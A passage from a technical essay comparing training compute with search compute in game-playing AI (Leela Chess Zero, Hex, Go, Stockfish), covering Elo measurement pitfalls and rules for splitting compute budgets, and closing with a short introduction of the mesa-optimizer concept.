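In a convolutional network, each layer passes information only between neighbouring squares. Leela Chess Zero's developers point out that information about a piece on h8 needs at least seven layers to reach a1, although a bishop can cross that diagonal in one move. They found that their convolutional networks often missed ideas involving distant squares.

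In a transformer, any square can take in information from any other within one layer. Leela-CF treats the 64 squares as its 64 input tokens. In each attention head, every square i gives every square j a score, and higher-scoring squares contribute more to what square i takes in:

score(i, j) = (q_i · k_j) / √d + b_ij.

The vectors q_i and k_j, of length d, encode the information the network has computed so far about the two squares. The first term therefore depends mainly on which pieces stand where. The second term, b_ij, is new, and Monroe and colleagues call it Geometric Attention Bias (GAB). It gives the head a measure of how closely two squares are connected on the board.

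The network recalculates b_ij for each position, so the connections between squares can change during a game. It compresses the whole board into a short list of numbers, then uses them to blend 256 learned templates, each a 64 × 64 table of connections. In one head, the connections cover many kinds of piece movement early on and mostly king moves in the endgame. In another example, with a white rook on c1 and a black knight on c5, the first term picks out the important pieces, GAB picks out the squares a rook's move away, and their sum singles out the knight.

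*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), the final version of DeepMind's study, describes a position encoding with a learned vector for each place in the input. This encoding has no built-in weakening with distance, so Monroe and colleagues seem to be mistaken about it when they argue that DeepMind's networks handle geometry badly because the encoding weakens the link between opposite corners. The encoding has no built-in chess geometry either, so the network has to learn all of it from examples.

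### Strength gained from design

To isolate the effect of GAB, Monroe and colleagues trained four small networks on the same games for the same number of steps. The networks differed in how they represented the positions of the squares, and one was also smaller than the others.

| Position encoding | Parameters | FLOP per evaluation | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A learned vector for each square | 3.7 million | 210 million | 0 | 61.0% |
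| A fixed bias for each displacement | 3.7 million | 210 million | +40 | 63.2% |
| GAB | 4.0 million | 228 million | +83 | 64.2% |
| GAB, smaller network | 2.5 million | 131 million | −4 | 61.5% |

GAB adds 83 points at nearly the same compute, or reaches the same strength with about 60% of the compute. Each rating has a margin of error of 18 points, so the gain is much larger than the uncertainty. All four networks are transformers with one token per square, so the test compares only the encoding. The gain may not hold for networks 50 times the size.

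The Leela developers' own record covers the full-size networks. It gives each policy's strength relative to the convolutional T78:

| Network | Date | Main change | FLOP per evaluation | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T78 | December 2021 | – | 12.5 billion | 0 |
| BT1 | August 2022 | transformer | 5.6 billion | +13 |
| BT2 | March 2023 | GAB, more heads | 4.0 billion | +123 |
| BT3 | October 2023 | more heads, new input layer | 4.2 billion | +179 |
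| BT4 | February 2024 | nearly twice the size | 7.6 billion | +270 |

Switching to a transformer added almost no strength but more than halved the compute. The next two networks added 166 points while using even less compute. Only the last gain, of 91 points, came mainly from a larger network. The networks may also have differed in training time, which is not in the record.

A new network design moves the whole equal-strength curve. A design that needs only 60% as much computation per evaluation as the old one saves 40% in both training and play. If we compared an old design that searches with a new one that doesn't, we would attribute the whole difference to extra training, when much of it came from the better design. An exchange rate therefore applies only within one family of networks, as in Jones's experiment, where every network had the same basic design.

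The benefit of network size is also hard to generalize from one study to another. The step from BT3 to BT4 is equivalent to about 350 rating points per tenfold increase in compute per evaluation, and the step between the two GAB networks to about 360. Both steps less than double the compute, so small rating errors have large effects on these estimates. Monroe and Chalmers tested two networks much further apart in compute. CF-6M reached 2105 with 214 million FLOP per evaluation and CF-240M reached 2347 with 12.8 billion, a gain of only 136 points per tenfold increase. That is close to the lower of the slopes for DeepMind's networks.

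### Leela-CF without search and AlphaZero with 400 simulations

In DeepMind's tournament, AlphaZero reached a rating of 2470 with 400 simulations per move. Leela-CF's value output reached 2466 without tree search. According to Monroe and Chalmers, one run of AlphaZero's network takes 1.77 billion FLOP, so 400 simulations take about 708 billion. Leela-CF's value output takes 152 billion per move, or 220 billion with 29 legal moves. At face value, better training and a better design have replaced the search and cut the compute per move by a factor of three to five. Leela-CF's policy alone is 96 points weaker than AlphaZero with search and uses 1/93 of the compute.

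The near-tie is inexact because the two ratings come from different tournaments. The ratings of DeepMind's two smaller networks each changed by less than 20 points between the tournaments, but AlphaZero's changed more. From the first version of DeepMind's study to the final one, its policy's rating rose from 1620 to 1777 and its value network's from 1853 to 1992. If AlphaZero's rating with search is equally sensitive to the choice of opponents, the true gap could be well over 100 points in either direction.

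The training also differed in almost every respect. AlphaZero's convolutional network has 27.6 million parameters, a seventh of Leela-CF's. If its 44 million training games, at 800 simulations per move, were as long as Leela's, generating them took about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, a twentieth of the estimate for CF-240M's games. Using that estimate for Leela-CF, 1.3 orders of magnitude of training compute replaced 0.5 to 0.7 orders of magnitude of test-time compute, or 0.4 to 0.5 per order of magnitude of training. That is well below the 1.18 for Hex, but it isn't a measured exchange rate, because the network design changed along with the training. Ruoss and colleagues similarly warn that some conclusions from their own table hold only within their family of models.

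AlphaZero is also a weak baseline by current standards. In DeepMind's tournament, the Leela network T82 reached a rating of 2858 with 400 simulations, almost 400 points above Leela-CF's value play, though it has little more than half as many parameters. Leela-CF without search has caught up with AlphaZero's search from 2017, but not with search that uses a network of Leela-CF's own generation.

### The same network inside the engine

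Search remains useful as searchless networks get better, because better networks also improve the search. Monroe and colleagues put Leela-CF and the older convolutional network into the full Leela engine and had the two versions play 2,000 games at each of three time limits.

| Simulations per game, older version | Leela-CF's gain | Wins, losses, draws |
|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | 112 Elo | 846, 223, 931 |
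| 320,000 | 111 Elo | 806, 186, 1,008 |
| 640,000 | 105 Elo | 779, 190, 1,031 |

The margin of error on each gain is 7 points, so quadrupling the search hardly reduced the benefit of the better network. For comparison, Stockfish gained about 46 points in a similar test between versions 16 and 17, after 14 months of development.

Without search, the two networks' policies are 278 points apart. The older network therefore seems to gain about 170 points more from search than the newer one, as expected if a better network leaves less for search to correct. But about half of the engine games were draws, which compress rating differences, so some of the 170 points may come from the rating scale.

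Versions of Leela with Chessformer networks have also won three Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) events, including a knockout cup in which Leela beat Stockfish in the final. Stockfish is still the TCEC champion. It beat Reckless 59–41 in the Season 29 title match, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Chessdom also reported that Leela had missed the title match for the first time in many seasons.

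### Training a network specifically to play without search

Leela-CF learned to imitate a search but played without one. Miłosz and colleagues saw two problems with this. The move a search visits most isn't always the best choice for a player that can't calculate the follow-up, and a player without search reaches different positions from those in the training games. In August 2026, they reported trying to fix both problems by training BT4 further on games it played against itself without search.

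The method judges each move by how much it changes the expected score. If v is the expected score for the player to move, between 0 and 1, the advantage of a move is

A = (1 − v after the move) − v before the move.

If a player's expected score is 0.55 before a move and the opponent's is 0.40 after it, the player's expected score after the move is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. The move's advantage is 0.60 − 0.55 = +0.05, so training makes it more likely. In the main version, a penalty keeps the network from moving away from moves that the original BT4 rated highly. Each run had 2,000 updates and used about 2 million positions.

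| Network | Puzzles solved | Elo relative to BT4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original BT4 | 93.9% | 0 |
| Main version, adaptive randomness | 94.9% | +12 |
| Main version, fixed randomness | 94.7% | +17 |
| Range of all eight self-play versions | 94.0–94.9% | −6 to +17 |
| Trained on puzzle solutions only | 96.8% | −258 |

The self-play ratings have a margin of error of about 8 points. Miłosz and colleagues trained each version only once and chose the settings from a larger set, so even the 17-point gain is probably slightly overstated. Training the networks directly for searchless play thus helped them solve more puzzles but left their playing strength almost unchanged.

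The network that trained only on puzzles won 169 games against the original and lost 730. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the losses to the choice of positions. Puzzles come from outside the network's own games, so training on them improved its tactics but weakened the rest of its play.

In their tests, a single evaluation also became less accurate as checkmates took more moves. The original BT4 solved 99.9% of puzzles with a checkmate in one move, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. Self-play training raised the figure for four moves to about 81%. Most of the gains came in positions where BT4 had nearly chosen the right move. In 71% of the positions where BT4 went wrong, the right move was its second choice, and the main version corrected 29% of these. It corrected none of the positions where BT4 had given the right move a probability below 5%. A tree search would try such moves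 given enough simulations.

The small gain in strength doesn't prove that imitating search was already the best possible training. Two million positions is tiny next to the 15 billion used to train CF-240M, and the penalty was designed to keep the network close to its starting point. A long run from scratch, with no search at any stage, would be a much stronger test.

### Predicting future positions instead of searching them

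Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, tried to replace the search tree with a network that writes out the likely continuation before it moves. Their 7-million-parameter network, DiffuSearch, starts with the current position and a row of blanks for its next move, the resulting position, the opponent's reply and so on, up to four moves in all. Over 20 steps it fills in the blanks, keeps the highest-confidence entries and redoes the rest. Then it plays the first move in the row. Its training examples were lines of best play according to Stockfish.

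Ye and colleagues compared it with ordinary transformers trained on the same games, including one whose policy and value networks guided an MCTS of 100 simulations:

| Agent | Elo, 10,000 training games | Elo, 100,000 training games |
|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 1075 | 1467 |
| One evaluation per legal move | 1294 | 1521 |
| MCTS, 100 simulations | 1186 | 1469 |
| DiffuSearch | 1728 | 1995 |

DiffuSearch beat MCTS by more than 500 points in both cases, but the search was unusually weak. With 100,000 games, MCTS added 2 points to the policy's rating, whereas 400 simulations added 693 to AlphaZero's. The likely cause is the value network, which played at only 1078 on its own and so gave the search bad evaluations. Predicting the future can therefore beat searching with a poor value network, but nobody appears to have tested DiffuSearch against a search with a good one. Stockfish, at 2689,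 was still far ahead of DiffuSearch.

The most useful finding is that learning to predict future moves helped only when the network also learned to predict the positions in between. The plain policy chose Stockfish's move 22% of the time. Predicting future moves alone lowered this to 15%, while predicting the positions as well raised it to 41%. When Ye and colleagues replaced Stockfish's later moves with random legal ones but kept the resulting positions correct, accuracy was still 39%, so most of the benefit apparently came from learning how moves change the board rather than from seeing good play. The predictions also got worse the further ahead they went. The first move was almost always legal, but the fourth was legal only about half the time.

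DiffuSearch doesn't use a search tree, but it runs the network 20 times per move on an input four times as long as the policy network's. This takes about as much arithmetic as 80 ordinary evaluations, while the MCTS it beat used at least 100 evaluations.

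## Chess: more search on an unchanged network

In chess, the trade also depends on the search slope, which is the Elo gained when the same evaluator searches longer. Engine testers measure it by giving one copy of a program more time than the other. Doubling the search can add from about 20 to more than 140 points, depending on how much the program already searches, which openings the games start from and how many games end in draws.

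### From one evaluation to 100,000 searches

The 2017 AlphaZero paper has the best-known curve of strength against thinking time. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more from extra time than Stockfish did, but they plotted the gains without giving numerical values. The 2018 journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), instead reports matches in which AlphaZero had less time than Stockfish. AlphaZero still won with a tenth as much time, so it was far ahead, but we can't work out from this result how much strength each doubling of thinking time adds.

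Braun's *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* gives figures for a network with 6.3 million parameters. In the last column, play without search counts as one evaluation.

| Searches per move | Elo | Gain per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1658 | – |
| 100 | 2456 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 2925 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3251 | 41 |

Each rating comes from a 100-game match against Stockfish 13, limited to a fixed number of positions per move. Braun tried two limits at each search budget and kept the rating from the closer match. At 100 searches, the two ratings differ by 128 points. Using the weaker opponent every time gives gains of 101, 149, 74 and 54 points per doubling, so the decline doesn't depend on how Braun chose between the ratings. Some of the decline may come from running searches in parallel, because each search then starts without the results of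 the others. The 10,000-search matches ran four searches at a time, and the 100,000-search matches ran sixteen.

The ratings for the limited versions of Stockfish come from Meloni (2021), *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*. Meloni also tested Leela, whose rating rose from just above 2200 with one node to about 3000 with 100 nodes. The rating nearly levelled off beyond 10,000 nodes.

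Braun also trained a much smaller network, with 470,000 parameters, on stored self-play data. It reached a rating of 2873 with 100,000 searches, while the larger network should reach that rating with roughly 800 searches. If arithmetic per search grows in proportion to parameters, the larger network would need about a tenth of the compute per move to play equally well. The small network didn't generate its own training games, so this comparison doesn't measure how much search compute a given amount of training compute can replace.

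### Longer searches by Stockfish and Komodo

Conventional engines examine far more positions, and their gains also shrink as they get more time. *Useful data*, a page on the Stockfish project's wiki, has results for several versions of the engine. In games with 60 seconds per side plus 0.6 seconds per move, an older version with eight times the usual time won 561 games, lost 5 and drew 434, a gain of 218 rating points, or 73 per doubling of time. With 10 seconds per side, two matches together imply about 131 points per doubling. In 2023, the developers switched off a feature that speeds up evaluation, which cut Stockfish's speed by 46% and its rating by 68 points, or about 76 points per doubling of speed.

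The longest series comes from *Doubling of time control*, a chess programming forum thread in which corres, Simon and fastgm discuss a 2016 experiment. The engine Komodo 9.3 played itself, with one side always having twice as much time. It played 3,000 games at each of eight doublings, from 10 seconds per side up to 43 minutes. The successive gains were 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 points. Each doubling let Komodo look roughly the same distance further ahead, about 1.8 plies (moves by one side), so extra plies were worth less and less.

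Testers of older engines found the same pattern. According to rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, the engine ProDeo gained 429 points from its second ply, 134 from its eleventh and 98 from its sixteenth. In the late 1990s, many people expected engines to draw most of their games once they searched 14 plies, but ProDeo still gained 76 points from its fifteenth. Monty Newborn's 2011 book *Beyond Deep Blue* gives a rule of thumb of 100 points per doubling of time, as JayRod and Blass note in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*

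Plies are a poor measure of compute. Stockfish skips most legal moves, and at high depths each extra ply multiplies the number of positions searched by only about 1.5.

### How draws compress the scale

Elo counts a draw as half a win, so a match with many draws gives a small rating difference even when one side wins nearly all the other games. In an example from the Stockfish project's FAQ, a player with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws scores 58.5%, a lead of only 60 Elo points. Without the draws, the lead would be 391 points. In its 2018 match against Stockfish, AlphaZero had 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws, a lead of 52 points.

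Strong engines draw more often as they get more time, so some of the decline in the gain per doubling comes from the rating scale. In at least some tests, the rest comes from a real drop in the benefit of extra time. When Stockfish 9 played itself on rebel13.nl, doubling the time added 109 points at 15 seconds for 40 moves and 66 points at two minutes. The share of draws rose from 55% to 63%, but the side with more time also won a smaller share of the decisive games, as its wins per loss fell from about 5.1 to 3.1. At 20 minutes the ratio was 2.3, though from only 100 games.

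The Stockfish project also uses a measure that depends much less on draws. Testers play each opening twice with colours reversed and count only the pairs in which one side scored more than the other:

pair score = 100 × log10((2 × pairs won 2–0 + pairs won 1½–½) / (2 × pairs lost 0–2 + pairs lost ½–1½)).

In one set of matches, Stockfish 14 played Stockfish 17, first with equal time and then with up to eight times as much. The testers repeated the matches with two sets of openings, one of which gives one side a clear advantage to reduce the number of draws. These are the average gains for Stockfish 14 over the three doublings:

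| Stockfish 17's time per side | Openings | Elo per doubling | Pair score per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | unbalanced | 61 | 67 |
| 10 seconds | ordinary | 41 | 64 |
| 60 seconds | unbalanced | 39 | 57 |
| 60 seconds | ordinary | 21 | 52 |

The two scales use different units, so only the changes within each column are comparable. From the top row to the bottom, the Elo gain falls by almost two thirds, but the pair score falls by less than a quarter. Draws therefore explain most of the apparent decline in the benefit of search in these matches. In the slowest games with ordinary openings, 92% of the pairs were tied.

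A figure such as "70 Elo per doubling" means little without the openings and the time control. Laskos, a regular contributor to the forum, had predicted that doubling the time would add nothing once Komodo reached 3700 to 3800 Elo. He withdrew such general claims in 2020 because the gain depends on the openings, the opponents and how the rating formula treats draws. Ratings from different time controls aren't comparable either. Stockfish 17.1 is rated almost 3800 on blitz lists and 3600 on lists for slower games. Kominek (2026) explains in *Real engine ELO* that the lists cover separate pools of players and that faster games produce larger rating gaps between engines.

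A safer method is to give the weaker program more time until the match is even. *Useful data* estimates that Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as much time as Stockfish 17 to match it in the 10-second games, and 16 times as much in the 60-second games. The figure of 16 is an extrapolation, since the tests stopped at 8. For the 10-second games, interpolating between the results gives 6.5 times with unbalanced openings and 5.3 times with ordinary ones. These two figures differ much less than the Elo gains do.

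### Search, data and network size in one experiment

Few chess experiments vary both training and search. *Efficient Thinking* (Alsakka, 2026) varies both, using a convolutional network of 3.45 million parameters trained on up to 394 million positions evaluated by Stockfish. Alsakka is an amateur who ran the experiments on two desktop computers, self-published the work and posted it on a forum for comment.

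| Change | Elo gained |
|---|---|
| From no search to 800 simulations | 286 (2448 to 2734) |
| From 800 to 12,800 simulations | 233 (2734 to 2967) |
| Twice the parameters, with 800 simulations | 32 |
| Eight times the training data | about 90 |

Alsakka puts the gain beyond 800 simulations at about 55 points per doubling, with no sign of levelling off. That size is plausible, since Braun found 57 between 1,000 and 10,000 searches. But the ratings have error margins of 76 to 115 points, larger than the gain at any single step. If the errors are independent, the true average could be anywhere from about 25 to 90 points per doubling, and it is impossible to tell from these data whether the gains are levelling off.

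The gain from the first 800 simulations is even less certain. Against an earlier set of opponents, Alsakka rated the network at about 2150 without search and 2800 with it, a gain of about 650 points instead of 286. He says the two sets of ratings agree within 100 points, but the ratings without search differ by 298. In DeepMind's tournament, AlphaZero gained 693 points from 400 simulations and Leela gained 566, which makes the larger figure more believable.

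Alsakka concludes that search matters most, then data, and network size least. His test is too imprecise to support the claim about network size. DeepMind's chess networks gained about 40 to 60 points per doubling of parameters, and his error margins of about 80 points are too wide to detect a gain of that size. Each network also made only one pass through the data. Without search, the doubled network was slightly weaker than the original, so it may have needed longer training.

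The data result gives a rough exchange rate between training compute and search. Fitting the network to eight times the data takes eight times the compute, so the 90-point gain is 30 points per doubling. Search beyond 800 simulations gains an average of 58 points per doubling, so one doubling of training compute is worth about 0.5 doublings of search. This estimate leaves out the compute Stockfish used to label the positions. The margin of error on the 90 points is also about as large as the gain itself, so the true rate could be close to zero or about twice as high.

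### A 200-point difference hidden by rating noise

Alsakka's most useful result is a mistake he caught in his own work. He rated his programs on a ladder of Stockfish opponents with fixed nominal ratings, usually playing 20 to 40 games against each. He then tried dividing 800 simulations differently. The program searched all the moves briefly, kept the most visited, and searched those more deeply, in up to ten stages.

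The ten-stage version was 4.8 times faster than ordinary MCTS. On the ladder, it was rated 2570 and ordinary MCTS 2683, each with a margin of 89 points. The margin on the difference between the ratings is about 126 points, so the results were consistent with anything from a gain of 13 points to a loss of 239, though Alsakka read them as equal strength. He then had the two versions play each other over thousands of games with matched openings. The ten-stage version was about 200 points weaker with equal simulations. With equal time it was 17 points weaker, with a 95% interval from 66 points weaker to 31 stronger, so the test showed no clear net benefit from using it.

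In another test, he made random changes to a network's weights and picked the best of 16 variants in each round. The final winner seemed to be 47 points stronger than the original, even after a 120-game check, but in a 400-game rematch it was 24 to 41 points weaker. Choosing the highest of many noisy ratings favours lucky networks. The same bias can affect a compute frontier because it keeps the best result at each training budget.

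Errors in ratings cause errors in any exchange rate calculated from them. At 58 points per doubling of search, an error of 89 points changes the estimated amount of search needed for equal strength by a factor of about 3, and an error of 200 points changes it by a factor of about 11. In Go, where a doubling can add about 200 points, an 89-point error would matter much less.

Direct matches reduce this problem, but they can exaggerate the gain from search. Alsakka's network was 260 points stronger with 3,200 simulations than with 800 when the two versions played each other, but only 105 points stronger on the ladder. This exaggeration matters less when the aim is to find two programs that score 50% against each other. An exchange rate also needs less precision than the Stockfish project's tests, which typically take tens of thousands of games to measure the small differences between top engines.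 A match of 1,000 games between equal players has a margin of error of about 22 points, or less with many draws. At 58 points per doubling of search, that is enough to determine the equal-strength search budget to within about 30%.

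## How the measurements compare and when extra training pays

Only the Hex experiment measured an exchange rate directly. The other rates combine results from different networks, and often from different rating pools. In the table, the training and search columns give Elo points per tenfold increase, and "inferred" marks figures that nobody measured directly.

| Case | Training | Search | Exchange rate | Range tested |
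|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, 9×9 | 510 | 300–425 (inferred) | 1.18 (measured) | 1–512 nodes; about 4,000-fold training |
| Connect Four | 220 | 157, on a language model | 0.8 (inferred) | 100–1,000 simulations |
| Pentago | 220 | – | – | 300 simulations only |
| Go, KataGo | several hundred (inferred) | 360–796 | 0.6–1.0 (inferred) | 1–512 visits; 31-fold training |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero | – | 495 | – | 1 to about 20,000 simulations |
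| Chess, DeepMind's transformers | 134–198, all from larger networks | – | – | no tree search; 30-fold size |
| Chess, Leela-CF against AlphaZero | – | – | 0.4–0.5 (inferred) | up to 400 simulations; 20-fold training |
| Chess, Braun's self-play network | – | 469, falling to 137 | – | 100–100,000 searches |
| Chess, Alsakka's network | about 100 | about 190 | 0.5 (inferred) | 800–12,800 simulations; 8-fold data |

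The inferred rates run from 0.4 to 1.0, all below the Hex figure. This is only weak evidence that Hex is unusual, because the shortcut behind the Connect Four rate gave an answer 40% too high when applied to Hex, and the error margins on Alsakka's ratings are consistent with any rate from zero to about one. Taken at face value, the rates, including the one for Hex, mean that ten times the training replaces between 2.5 and 15 times the search. Ord's looser rule in the Forethought essay converts to a rate between 1 and 2, so most of the estimates from games fall below that range.

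### Why the figures differ

Researchers count training compute in different ways. Neumann and Gros leave out the update steps, and the KataGo estimate uses processor time. For chess networks that learned from older searches, researchers also have to decide whether to count those searches. Multiplying every budget in a study by the same factor wouldn't change the slope, but adding the same fixed amount to every budget would. Monroe and Chalmers trained on games whose searches took about 400 times as much compute as fitting the network did. Any Elo gained by fitting for ten times as long on the same games would take only about 2% more training compute if the searches count, but ten times as much if they don't.

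How the extra training compute is used also matters. DeepMind used all of it to train larger chess networks, which gained less from ten times the compute per move than AlphaZero and Leela gained from ten times the simulations. On those figures, making the network larger saved no test-time compute, although the networks come from different families.

The gain from training one network further can differ from the slope along the compute frontier. In Connect Four, Neumann and Gros found that agents kept improving significantly after they had stopped being the best available for their training budget. Braun's result in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* was less encouraging. Strength levelled off when training continued past the main run, in tests with both 64 and 400 searches per move, and Braun expects more of the same training to add tens of points, not hundreds. Ten times the search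 still added 137 points at the largest budgets. The rate for continuing that run is therefore probably well below 1, whatever the rate would be along a frontier of different network sizes.

How much a program gains from training and from search depends on how far it is from perfect play. A Hex agent rated −500 has only 500 points left to gain, while Go programs still seem to be well below perfect play. The rate stays the same only if both gains shrink in the same proportion, which is not guaranteed. If ten times the training were worth 200 points to Braun's network at every search budget, the rate would be 0.4 between 100 and 1,000 searches and 1.5 between 10,000 and 100,000, because extra search adds fewer points at larger budgets.

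Network design can matter as much as a large increase in training. Alsakka found that a convolutional chess network with 3.45 million parameters matched a fully connected one with 14.4 million while learning from 22 times less data. The fully connected network also had a different training slope. Without search, four successive doublings of its data, from 23 to 375 million positions, added 80, 93, 82 and 29 points, though the last gain is too small to distinguish from noise. The average is about 230 points per tenfold increase, more than twice the figure in the table, which is for the convolutional network with search. This difference adds to the suspicion that Jones's use of fully connected networks affected the Hex slopes.

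Rating units cancel out of the exchange rate only when the training and search slopes come from the same rating pool, and in the Connect Four row they don't. The rate also depends on the test used, even within one project. Braun measured a gain of about 81 points per doubling of search in a test that ran from 200 to 1,600 visits against one opponent, while the project's final ratings imply 141 points per doubling between 100 and 1,000 searches. Dividing the same training slope by 81 instead of 141 makes the rate 1.7 times as large.

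### Epoch AI's estimate of the span

In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, a 2023 report for the research institute Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson examined how far such trades can go. For several techniques, they drew curves of constant performance, with training compute on one axis and inference compute (test-time compute) on the other. They defined the span of a trade as the part of the curve where the marginal exchange rate is better than 6 to 1. Outside that part, a developer has to add a lot of one kind of compute to save a little of the other.

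The maximum reported trade for Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) spans 1.6 orders of magnitude in both training and inference compute. In the summary table that Epoch AI reprints, the longest span is 3 orders of magnitude in training and 6 in inference. It belongs to repeated sampling, where a model makes many attempts and a test that needs little compute picks out a correct one. Chess and Go programs rarely have such a test, because checking that a move is best usually requires another search.

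The MCTS figure probably comes from Jones's Hex data, since no other experiment appears to have mapped which combinations of training and tree search give equal strength. If so, it estimates how far the Hex lines extend and is not a second measurement of the trade. The two descriptions also differ slightly. If the Hex rate were constant, 1.6 orders of magnitude of training would trade for 1.9 of search. The MCTS figure gives equal spans for training and search, which suggests a rate nearer 1, unless the two maximums belong to different levels of performance.

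The plateaus in Jones's curves may explain why the span shrinks sharply near perfect play. A developer who wants a nearly perfect player can't make up for a weak network with search, so they have only a narrow range of networks to choose from.

Villalobos and Atkinson also give a rule of thumb for all the techniques that cutting either training or search compute by a factor of ten requires increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. This can hold in both directions only if the equal-performance curves bend. Hex doesn't fit the rule because its curves are straight lines, and cutting search by a factor of ten there takes only about seven times as much training (10^0.85).

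*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI risk nonprofit MIRI, checks the rule against language models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To match a model with ten times its training compute, the less trained model needed 1.6 million tokens at test time instead of 111,300. MIRI calls this 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is 14.4, which is 1.16 orders. This is close to the Hex rate of 1.18, surely by coincidence, and only when measured in tokens. If the less trained model is also smaller, each of its tokens takes less compute. If compute per token grows as the square root of training compute, the rate in FLOP would be about 0.7.

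### Dividing a total budget

A developer who knows the exchange rate, r, can work out how to split a total budget between training and play, using a rule Ege Erdil derived for Epoch AI. In this rule, T is the training compute, and I is all the test-time compute the program will ever use, which is the compute per move times the number of moves.

Raising training by 1% adds 0.01 × T to the total. The program can then cut its search by about r percent and play as well as before, which saves 0.01 × r × I. The change reduces the total as long as r × I is larger than T. When r × I is smaller than T, the developer should do the opposite and train less. The total is lowest when

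T = r × I,

which gives training a share of r / (1 + r). With *a* and *b* as the Elo gains from ten times the training and ten times the search, r is a/b and the share becomes a / (a + b). Erdil states the same rule in factors of ten: if *b* factors of ten of training replace *a* factors of ten of inference, training should get a / (a + b) of the total.

Erdil's example has a rate of 2 and a budget of 300 units, split evenly between training and inference. Multiplying training by 10^0.1 and dividing inference by 10^0.2 leaves performance unchanged and reduces the total to about 283 units. Starting from 200 units for training and 100 for inference, the same change would raise the total to about 315. The even split was therefore not optimal, but it used only about 6% more compute than the adjusted split.

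At the Hex rate, training should get 1.18 / 2.18, or 54% of the total compute. The lowest inferred rate in the comparison table, 0.4, would give it 29%. Erdil points out that the best split puts more than ten times as much into one budget as the other only if the rate is below 0.1 or above 10. No estimate in the table comes near either value, so uncertainty about the exact rate matters little for dividing the compute.

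Self-play in Braun's chess run used an estimated 100 billion simulations, and fitting the network took only a few percent as much compute. The final run cost $43.20 in rented hardware. If the rate is near 1, the training and play budgets balance when the finished program has also used about 100 billion simulations in play. At 1,000 simulations per move, that is 100 million moves, or nearly 2 million games of average length. At 100,000 simulations per move, it is about 19,000 games. Someone who wanted to play only a few hundred games could have reached the same strength with less total compute by training less and searching longer.

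The rule depends only on the rate at the developer's current position, so it can hold even when the span is short. It stops working once a program uses only one evaluation per move, no matter how much of its total compute goes to playing. Erdil also notes that compute usually gets cheaper over time and that developers can't foresee demand. Both are reasons to favour search, because the developer pays for it only as people use the program.

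### Removing a 64-node search from a Hex program

Take an agent rated −500 on the 9×9 Hex board that searches 64 nodes per move. According to the frontier formula,

log10(training FLOP) = (4,400 + 430 × 9 − 500) / 510 = 15.24,

which is about 1.72 × 10^15 FLOP. Replacing its search takes about 34 times the training if the network stays the same size, and each evaluation takes 500,000 FLOP. The break-even point follows in three steps:

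- Extra training: 33 × 1.72 × 10^15 = 5.7 × 10^16 FLOP
- Saving per move: 63 × 500,000 = 3.15 × 10^7 FLOP
- Moves needed: 5.7 × 10^16 / (3.15 × 10^7) = 1.8 billion

A player makes at most 41 moves in a game on 81 cells, so it takes at least 44 million games for the extra training to save as much compute as it used. The break-even point would be 3.4 billion moves if ten times the training replaced only ten times the search, and 1.3 billion if it replaced twenty times the search.

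This calculation compares only two options, and for most lifetimes a different mix of training and search would use less compute. Over a lifetime of 1.8 billion moves, the 64-node agent and the searchless agent each use about 5.9 × 10^16 FLOP in total. An agent with 5.4 times the original training and a 9-node search would play equally well using about 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP. The next table applies Erdil's rule to other lifetimes, with every agent rated −500 and totals in units of 10^15 FLOP.

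| Moves over the program's lifetime | Total with 64 nodes | Total with one evaluation | Cheapest search | Total with that search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.8 | 58 | about 510 nodes | 0.6 |
| 100 million | 4.9 | 58 | 42 nodes | 4.6 |
| 1 billion | 34 | 59 | 12 nodes | 13 |
| 10 billion | 322 | 63 | 3 or 4 nodes | 38 |

The 64-node search is the best choice at about 45 million moves. Above that number, some extra training reduces total compute, but removing the search completely takes many more moves to justify. Going from two nodes to one requires another 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP of training and saves only 500,000 FLOP per move, so that last step saves compute overall only after about 50 billion moves. A developer who cared only about total compute would almost always keep a small search.

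The assumption of constant network size is questionable. In its favour, Neumann and Gros note that the networks of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were well below the optimal size that the Connect Four and Pentago trend predicts for their training compute, yet both programs became very strong. But the plateau in Braun's run shows that a small network can stop improving long before reaching 34 times its original training. The searchless Hex agent would also need more than three times the training with which a 64-node agent plays perfectly.

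A larger network reaches the break-even point sooner. If one evaluation takes as much compute as four nodes did before, replacing the search takes about 11 times the original training compute, and the savings from not searching make up for the extra training after roughly 540 million moves. The larger network uses four times as much compute per move as the small searchless one, so the small one uses less compute in total after about 27 billion moves.

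All these figures are in FLOP, but a developer may care more about time. A graphics processor handles many positions at once more efficiently than one after another. In Braun's tests at 1,000 searches per move, running sixteen searches in parallel made matches about eleven times faster. The estimated loss was 45 Elo points, which was within the margin of error. At 100 searches per move, the estimated loss was about 235 points. Running searches in parallel can therefore make a long search much faster without extra training, but a short search can be sped up much less before play weakens.

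## What the rates predict about forbidding deliberation

A trained network may end up running its own search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls such a network a *mesa-optimizer*. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimizer by this definition because it searches through possible weights. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, that network has its own objective in addition to the one the developers wrote.

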